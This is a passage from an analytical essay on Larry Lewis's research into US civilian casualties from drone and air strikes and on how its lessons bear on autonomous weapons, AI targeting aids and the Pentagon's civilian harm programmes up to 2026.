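For Pakistan, where the government had released no figures, Lewis turned to outside tallies. His study of April 2014 used data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, and the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, both of which mainly compiled press reports. The study reappeared two years later in a book, *Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016), which gives these figures for 2004 to 2013:

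| Source | Drone strikes | Civilians killed (minimum) | Strikes that killed civilians | Share of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 383 | 416 | 75 | 20% |
| New America, confirmed civilians only | 370 | 258 | 32 | 9% |
| New America, counting "unknown" dead as civilians | 370 | 456 | 75 | 20% |

Lewis prefers the last row because the law of war presumes that a person of doubtful status is a civilian. But that presumption is a rule about whom soldiers may attack, not evidence of who the dead were, so the last row could be too high. Its close match with the Bureau's count doesn't prove much either, because both organisations drew on similar news reports. The Pakistani government gave a UN investigator a more independent figure of at least 400 civilians killed by the strikes, and probably 200 more.

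The share of strikes that killed civilians fell over time. Before 2008 there were few strikes, and about two thirds of them killed civilians. The share fell to about a third in 2008 and 2009. According to CNA's summary of the study, it was about 8 percent for strikes since 2011, with a sharp drop in 2013. Galey (2014), a reporter for the Bureau, wrote that 2013 was the first year in which it recorded no confirmed civilian deaths in Pakistan. The United States used drones throughout, so the choice between drones and manned aircraft cannot explain the decline. This supports Lewis's argument that how forces choose and check their targets matters a great deal, although better missiles or less complete reporting may have contributed.

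Official statements implied far fewer civilian deaths. John Brennan, then a White House adviser, claimed in June 2011 that there had not been "a single collateral death" in ten months. Lewis thought such claims could be sincere but wrong. Fighters in Pakistan dressed like civilians, and misidentified civilians could be recorded as dead fighters. With few Americans on the ground, officials had only aerial surveillance to correct such errors. Press reports also suggested that officials counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless later intelligence showed otherwise.

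Something similar had happened in July 2008 at Deh Bala, in eastern Afghanistan. US aircraft struck a group of people walking to a wedding, and a military spokesman denied that any were civilians. The military acknowledged dozens of civilian casualties only after local people had identified the bodies and a US inquiry had followed.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, praised the study on Duck of Minerva but doubted part of this explanation. She pointed out that an enemy without uniforms could confuse human rights groups and the UN as easily as the US government, and that those organisations could misidentify people too. She found the reliance on air surveillance more convincing. Her objection about uniforms is fair, but an attacker is more likely to misidentify victims because it starts from the belief that they were fighters, while their neighbours usually know who they were.

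### Yemen and *Rethinking the Drone War*

*Improving Lethal Action* extended the analysis to Yemen with a comparison that Lewis called tentative. Of 69 operations there that the Bureau had confirmed as drone strikes, 19 (27.5 percent) killed civilians, compared with 8 of 107 other operations (7.5 percent). The difference may support the Afghan result, but the Bureau did not know what kind of attack the other operations were, and some may have been drone strikes. Reporters may also have looked harder at attacks that killed civilians and so been more likely to identify the aircraft.

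The death totals for Yemen are even less reliable. Lewis mentions a 2009 attack that killed 44 civilians, which he must have classed as a drone strike because his total for all other operations is only 28. The attack that best fits is the one at al-Majalah that December, which is generally attributed to cruise missiles. Reclassifying it would change the death totals considerably but the rates very little.

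A task force of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, had written that criticism of drones for killing too many civilians had "little basis in fact". Lewis called this unfounded, citing the Afghan and Yemeni figures. He was right that the criticism had a basis, though one year's figures from Afghanistan could not show whether it applied to every drone campaign. He mainly recommended an independent review with full access to operational data. The military and another agency, widely understood to be the CIA, were running separate campaigns under separate oversight, and he thought neither was learning enough from the other.

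*Rethinking the Drone War*, which Lewis wrote with Diane Vavrichek, added little new evidence about drones. It combined the Pakistan study and *Improving Lethal Action* with a third report from 2014 and a new one on the legitimacy of US operations. The 2014 report offered a way to compare policy options by military effectiveness and perceived legitimacy. One test of legitimacy was whether Americans would want other countries to copy what the United States did. In the preface, Lewis and Vavrichek report that the government, which by then employed Lewis, had already adopted several of their recommendations.

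### The 2016 executive order

From 2015, Lewis was the State Department's senior advisor on civilian protection, advising the assistant secretary for democracy, human rights and labor. He also joined the US delegation to the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Public accounts of the post otherwise mention mainly Executive Order 13732, which Obama signed on 1 July 2016. Lewis's CNA biography says he "authored" the order. CNA's *Civilian Harm Mitigation* more accurately calls him "a primary author", since others also worked on the order, including Luke Hartig, who described his part in Just Security's *I Helped Write the Exec Order on Public Reporting of Lethal Operations*.

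Much of the order restates Lewis's findings as policy. The White House's *United States Policy on Pre- and Post-Strike Measures to Address Civilian Casualties* (2016) begins by calling the protection of civilians "fundamentally consistent" with the effective use of force, which is close to the win-win claim. Under Section 2, agencies are to train people to avoid civilian casualties, take feasible precautions, consider outside evidence when investigating incidents, and offer condolences. In Just Security's *Reflecting on the Civilian Casualty Executive Order* (2019), Lewis traces this section to the Joint Staff's 2013 report on the lessons of Afghanistan.

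Section 3 addressed the dispute over numbers in Pakistan. It required the director of national intelligence to publish an annual count of strikes outside areas of active hostilities and of the combatants and civilians killed, and to explain where feasible why official figures differed from those of outside groups. Section 4 required the National Security Council's staff to convene agencies to discuss trends in civilian casualties. Lewis says these meetings were modeled on the monthly monitoring in Afghanistan, which had detected the rise in January 2011.

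Section 4 of the order is a weaker version of Lewis's method, which depended on comparing detailed cases from different units. The section sets no schedule and excludes discussion of specific incidents, which agencies continue to examine within their own chains of command. The order also does not create the independent review Lewis had wanted. Agencies have to follow Section 2 only where it is consistent with their mission, and nobody can enforce the order in court.

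### What remains in force

The public count ended under Donald Trump. His administration ignored the May 2018 deadline, Fortune (2019) reported, and in March 2019 he revoked Section 3. Trump noted in his order (Federal Register, 2019) that Congress already required the Pentagon to report civilian casualties each year. Lewis conceded that the Pentagon's part of the count had become largely redundant. The report to Congress was more detailed in some ways, since it included the injured and separated the figures by region. But it left out strikes by other agencies and gave no combatant deaths for comparison.

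Lewis also suspected that the government was neglecting Section 4, because the rate of civilian harm in Iraq and Syria had risen sharply in 2017. This is weak evidence, since officials may have met and discussed the rise without stopping it.

Trump's 2019 order left the other sections unchanged, and they appear to remain in force in 2026. The *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), from the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, lists the earlier order "as amended" among the department's current guidance. It also shows that the center had little capacity left to carry out the order, with staff falling from about 40 in January 2025 to 9 by the end of that September.

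The Pentagon still reports to Congress. It acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, a total that omits deaths from its attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) cites figures that attribute 148 of the deaths to two air strikes in Yemen, on a port and a migrant detention centre. Defense One (2026) reported that by August 2026 the Pentagon was considering whether to restore part of its civilian protection programme.

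## Applying the lessons to military AI, 2017–2026

Governments had been discussing lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that may cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Lewis had attended the talks for the United States. By 2018 about two dozen countries wanted to ban the weapons before anyone built them. Many others wanted some form of human control but disagreed about what that meant. Some campaigners insisted that a person had to approve each attack, while the US government spoke of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Lewis, who founded CNA's Center for Autonomy and AI, thought the discussion was too theoretical.

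### The argument of *Redefining Human Control*

In *Redefining Human Control*, the 2018 CNA paper, Lewis used his casualty studies to argue against relying on a person at the trigger. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People often make mistakes when they decide to fire.
2. In Afghanistan, civilian casualties fell after forces moved some tasks, such as learning an area's pattern of life, to an earlier point in the targeting process.
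3. Drones did worse than manned aircraft despite good cameras and small weapons, so the weapon platform alone does not determine the risk.
4. Rules for autonomous weapons should therefore aim to reduce inadvertent engagements, using controls throughout the targeting process, instead of concentrating on who pulls the trigger.

The first premise is well supported. At a UN meeting in 2017, one participant worried that an autonomous weapon could not tell that an apparent fighter was mentally ill. Lewis replied that US soldiers in Afghanistan had several times killed people who seemed threatening and learned only later that they were mentally ill or impaired.

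The second claim is weaker. Training and leadership in Afghanistan changed at the same time, and people still made the decision to fire. The Afghan experience therefore suggests that earlier controls help when forces add them to a human decision to fire, but it provides little evidence about what happens when those controls replace that decision.

Some of Lewis's cases show why that matters. One helicopter crew chose not to fire on the two children digging in the road, and the pilots at Uruzgan stopped shooting when they noticed women's clothing. A study of civilian casualties will mostly miss decisions like the helicopter crew's, because nobody was hurt.

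Lewis wants to keep people in the process. He calls human judgment "essential" and proposes a "safety net" of careful targeting, government oversight and new kinds of testing for systems that change as they learn. His evidence supports adding this safety net, but not his further recommendation that the UN talks shift their focus from human control to outcomes, since having a human make the decision to fire could help produce good outcomes.

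### The Patriot shootdown

Lewis works through one case in detail to show how many chances for control come before a weapon is fired. On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An E-3 early warning aircraft tracked them and reported them as friendly. A US Patriot missile unit near Karbala also tracked them, but did not connect its tracks with the E-3's and listed the jets as unknown.

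The Patriot system then misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area the system was defending. The operator, who had not been monitoring the available information, ordered the firing units into "operate" mode without examining the track. A few seconds later the system fired automatically, and its missile killed the pilot.

Lewis finds several earlier points at which people could have prevented this:

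- Planners chose to put Patriots in that area, and did not set up corridors for aircraft returning to base.
- The E-3 crew did not work towards a picture of the airspace that everyone shared.
- Training and doctrine had not taught Patriot operators to compare their own sensor data with other information.
- The unit did not tell higher headquarters, which might have known more, that it was about to engage.

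The list is convincing, and a rule that only required an operator's approval would have addressed none of it. But supporters of human control can cite the same case, because a machine made the crucial misclassification and the operator approved the result without checking it. They would say the operator had control in name only, and that the remedy is to give operators the time and information to make a real decision. Lewis acknowledges that the Patriot was an automated system that applied preset criteria, not an autonomous weapon.

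### The Red Cross and misplaced trust

The International Committee of the Red Cross also considered human control beyond the decision to fire. It distinguished three stages at which people can exercise control: developing and testing the weapon, activating it, and operation, when the weapon selects and attacks targets. In the Patriot case, activation was the switch to "operate" mode. But the Red Cross thought it likely that people would still need control over the final stage, such as the ability to call off an attack. Lewis reports this from correspondence with Neil Davison of the Red Cross in January 2018.

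Lewis considers the three stages too narrow. He prefers researcher Merel Ekelhof's approach, which treats the whole targeting process as a means of human control, and he points out that planning and coordination already count as control under US military doctrine. He also argues that obeying humanitarian law is necessary but not enough, since US forces reduced casualties in Afghanistan by doing more than the law required. These points don't really address the Red Cross's claim, which was about what the law requires, because a check can be a legal duty even if people often perform it badly.

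In 2021 the Red Cross called for new binding rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people, and restrict the rest. The rules would still allow some weapons aimed at objects such as incoming missiles, which is roughly where Lewis wants militaries to start.

Lewis makes a stronger argument against focusing on the decision to fire when he discusses AI that only recommends targets. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for instance, uses AI to help identify objects in drone video. A person still decides whether to attack, so this use would satisfy a rule requiring human approval. But Lewis warns that people may trust a computer's recommendation without question, as some Tesla drivers did when they left all the driving to an "autopilot" not designed for it. He wanted the UN talks to cover such systems too.

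The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) gives an example of this tendency, known as automation bias, in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. In 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes displayed an Iranian airliner as a fighter jet. The crew had data that contradicted the label, including the aircraft's size, but shot it down, killing 290 civilians.

### Starting with easier settings

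Lewis proposes a "crawl-walk-run" approach. Militaries would first use autonomous weapons where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as under water and in air defence, or against distinctive targets such as missiles and armoured vehicles. They would learn from the results before trying harder uses. This is sensible, since much of the UN debate had focused on the hardest case, telling insurgents from civilians in a city.

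But air defence is a riskier starting point than it sounds, because a setting that is easy most of the time may still produce a disaster when an airliner appears. The Patriot shootdown happened in air defence, and Lewis warns that friendly fire remains a risk there. The crew of the Vincennes also thought they were defending their ship against an air attack when they shot down an airliner and killed civilians.

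### Lessons from self-driving cars

Lewis compared autonomous weapons with self-driving cars to show why following rules is not enough. He cited a 2015 University of Michigan study that found self-driving cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, though they were never at fault. They obeyed the traffic rules but failed to anticipate other people's bad driving. Lewis wanted weapons to do the equivalent of defensive driving, avoiding mistakes as well as complying with the law.

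The crash figure is out of date, since it came from early test cars that had driven little more than a million miles. Waymo's driverless taxis have since driven tens of millions of miles, and the company's published comparisons show far fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. A machine that starts out worse than people can therefore become better than them, which helps Lewis's general case for judging autonomy by results.

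The newer data also show that such a judgment requires accumulated experience. Waymo could gain it on ordinary streets, where crashes usually leave a record and few people try hard to deceive the car, but weapons face opponents who will try to deceive them. Crootof describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines got past a system trained to recognise them. Some turned somersaults, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree.

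### Comparing error rates

Lewis recommends that governments compare how often autonomous weapons and other weapons cause inadvertent engagements. He argues that if autonomous weapons cause them less often, humanitarian law might even require their use as a "feasible precaution". He draws on the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who see no moral dilemma in using such weapons if they pose less risk to civilians than human combatants do.

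The casualty studies show that people make mistakes, but they don't show that the rate would be lower with autonomous weapons, because they include no such weapons for comparison. A fair comparison would also need similar missions, and differences between missions had already affected Lewis's comparison of drones with manned aircraft.

Even if AI lowers the share of strikes that harm civilians, more civilians could die, because AI can increase the number of attacks. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes and harms civilians in 5 percent of them, or 50. If AI helps it carry out 5,000 strikes and the rate drops to 2 percent, 100 strikes harm civilians. Crootof makes this point about speed and scale, and adds that AI can magnify human errors such as the tendency to see what one expects. Machine errors may also be correlated. Software that mistakes a sickle for a rifle can repeat the error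 wherever the military uses it, so the flaw can affect more places than one soldier's mistake would.

Other objections do not depend on error rates. Some people think it violates human dignity for a machine to decide to kill someone, however accurate it is. Lewis mentions such moral objections but says he will not try to settle them. Others fear that nobody would be accountable for a machine's mistake. That objection is weaker than it looks, because people already often escape responsibility. As Crootof explains, neither criminal law nor the law of state responsibility normally provides a remedy when a wartime killing is a genuine accident. Still, when a person decides to fire, they can explain what they saw and why they fired, and Lewis's reconstructions depended on knowing what each participant had understood.

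### Twelve pathways to harm

In a 2019 CNA report, Lewis considered how the Navy could make AI for warfighting safer. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, which he wrote with Ilachinski in 2022, instead examines how militaries could use AI specifically to protect civilians. Six governments, including the United States, had suggested in 2021 that the UN talks also consider this use.

Lewis and Ilachinski reason that AI is good at narrow, well-defined problems, so they first need to define how civilians come to harm. They sort the causes into two types of misidentification and three of collateral damage:

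| Cause | How it happens |
|---|---|
| Misperception | Troops take civilians for a threat because of their appearance, behaviour or other information |
| Misassociation | Troops connect information about a real target with the wrong person, vehicle or place |
| Expected collateral damage | The attacker foresees harm to civilians and accepts it as proportionate |
| Unanticipated presence | The attacker fails to notice civilians near the target, or they arrive later |
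| Unanticipated effects | The weapon misses, causes damage beyond the target or sets off a second explosion |

CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, a 2023 brief that names Lewis as its contact, divides these further into 12 pathways. It reports that each of more than 2,000 incidents involved at least one pathway, and that AI could at least partly mitigate all 12. But it does not give the number of incidents for each pathway, so readers cannot tell which remedy would save the most people. Lewis and Ilachinski do report that the attacker had not anticipated the harm in most of the collateral damage cases they reviewed.

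### Four proposed alerts

Lewis and Ilachinski suggest starting with four functions. One would detect people or vehicles moving into the target area. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing and lose sight of the surroundings, and in Afghanistan some crews learned to switch to a wider view first. Software could monitor the surroundings while they are zoomed in.

Another would compare the images used for the collateral damage estimate with newer ones and point out changes, such as extra cars beside a building. A third would warn the crew that they were no longer watching the vehicle they had started following. The last would recognise protective symbols such as the red cross, which operators can miss, partly because infrared sensors make colours hard to distinguish. Software that received only infrared images would presumably have the same trouble. The Australian military has tested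 symbol recognition in field experiments.

These are modest, practical ideas, and each responds to a problem the analysts had seen in real attacks. But none of the four deals directly with misperception. They would not have shown the soldiers in Kunar that the figures on the ridge were girls cutting grass. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest addressing that kind of error by using AI to build a better picture of normal civilian life or to prompt a pause before an attack. Those tasks are much harder to define.

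They also give no estimates of how often the alerts would be right. False alarms could be a serious problem when the danger is rare. Suppose civilians wander into the target area in 2 of every 100 strikes. An alert that catches 90 percent of these cases but also goes off in 10 percent of the other strikes would produce about 1.8 correct warnings and 9.8 false ones. Fewer than one warning in six would be correct. A false alarm may cause only a short delay, but crews who get many of them may start ignoring the alert. Crews may also assume nobody is there when the alert stays silent, which is the misplaced trust Lewis warned about in 2018.

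### The Kabul strike

Lewis and Ilachinski apply their ideas to a US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Afghanistan. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military said it had hit a suicide bomber from the local branch of Islamic State on his way to attack the airport, but the man it had targeted was an aid worker.

In their view, the strike combined misidentification with collateral damage. An alert about people entering the area might have given the decision-makers reason to look again, especially if it had triggered an automatic pause. A record of civilian locations might also have helped. The car had reportedly stopped at the aid organisation's office that day, but the military's process for tracking a suspect checked visits against suspected enemy locations, not civilian ones.

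That last suggestion is the most valuable, because it addresses the mistake about the driver. The alert alone might have saved the children but left the driver a target. But this was a paper exercise, done with knowledge of what had gone wrong. Nobody ran the software on the drone's video, or on video from other strikes to see how often it would have raised an alarm. Poor images may also have limited what software could do. According to Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, the Air Force's inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video had contributed to the error.

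### From proposals to software

Software from Palantir, a data company that works on Maven, appears to be the closest thing in use to these alerts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a demonstration in June 2025. One tool searches the area around a proposed target for places such as schools and hospitals, using the military's no-strike list and any other data the customer chooses. Another, an optional part of a targeting application that the US Air Force uses, looks for signs of civilians and can track people passing through. A human confirms or rejects what it finds.

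This closely resembles what Lewis and Ilachinski proposed, but the description comes from Palantir's engineers, who offered no evidence that the software had reduced casualties. Such software can also speed up attacks. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict sees a tension between that speed and the time needed to understand who is in the area. She points to reports that Israel used AI in Gaza to generate new targets after its existing list ran out. Israel says human analysts made the final decisions.

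David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, thinks such tools are useful in counterinsurgency but would not apply to a war with China, in which the United States might have to hit thousands of targets a day. Lewis had already turned to wars on that scale in *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024), which he wrote with Verleysen and other colleagues for the Pentagon. The Pentagon's policy at the time was to be ready to limit civilian harm in any environment.

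The 2023 brief proposed another way to correct the military's focus on threats. The US Agency for International Development was leading work on a secure system that would collect aid organisations' reports of their locations and send them directly into military networks. The Trump administration closed the agency in 2025.

### The 2022 plan and its dismantling

For a time, the Pentagon adopted much of what Lewis had been recommending since 2013. In August 2022 it published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The DoD Inspector General (2026) cites an official review that found nine earlier studies "fundamental" to the plan. Lewis's paper on the nine lessons was probably one of these studies, because the oldest dated from April 2013 and the Joint Staff was among their publishers.

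The plan called for a shared database and specialist staff at military commands. It also created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which resembled the permanent office Lewis had wanted. Congress required the center by law. According to Crootof, the plan included instructions to use AI tools to reduce risk. CNA had an interest in the plan's success, since it lists both the center and the Pentagon's chief AI office among the clients of its civilian harm work.

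Progress was slow even before Donald Trump returned to office. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the committee in charge did not assign primary responsibility for the actions until December 2024. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. Officials then proposed major changes, and work stalled. The department stopped funding the database, which was due to start that October. It fully achieved none of the 11 objectives.

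Senior commanders had wanted to keep the programme. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Defense One, 2026, originally from ProPublica) describes a poll in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave them a choice of a 65 percent staff cut, a small central office or abolition. Nine chose the staff cut as the least damaging, and two rejected all three. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". Its civilian protection staff still fell from 16 to one, and the whole programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen.

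At the start of the war with Iran in early 2026, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) reports that it killed more than 150 people, 120 of them children. Early reports on the military's investigation blamed outdated intelligence. Democratic senators asked whether the staff cuts had contributed. The public evidence does not settle that question or show whether AI helped select the school, though the Pentagon used AI tools in the war. Crootof argues that even if AI did help select it, the main fault would lie with a targeting process that let bad information through. Lewis made essentially the same argument in 2018. Checking what a building is currently used for is the sort of task he and Ilachinski had hoped AI could help with.

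The AI that the center was actually developing was an assistant to speed up its assessments. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported on the assistant in July, drawing on an unreleased Pentagon document. If these assessments estimate the harm that attacks have caused, the assistant would be used only after a strike, unlike the four alerts. Faster assessments could still help forces learn from mistakes. But the department had scrapped the database meant to hold the records, and defense officials told Turse that the center's remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

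In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring the program with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its former size. Regional commands would get their specialists back, and the center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. The commanders supported the plan, but it was still only a proposal in late August. In September, officials from several countries met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war, as part of an effort the United States had co-founded. No American delegation attended (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).
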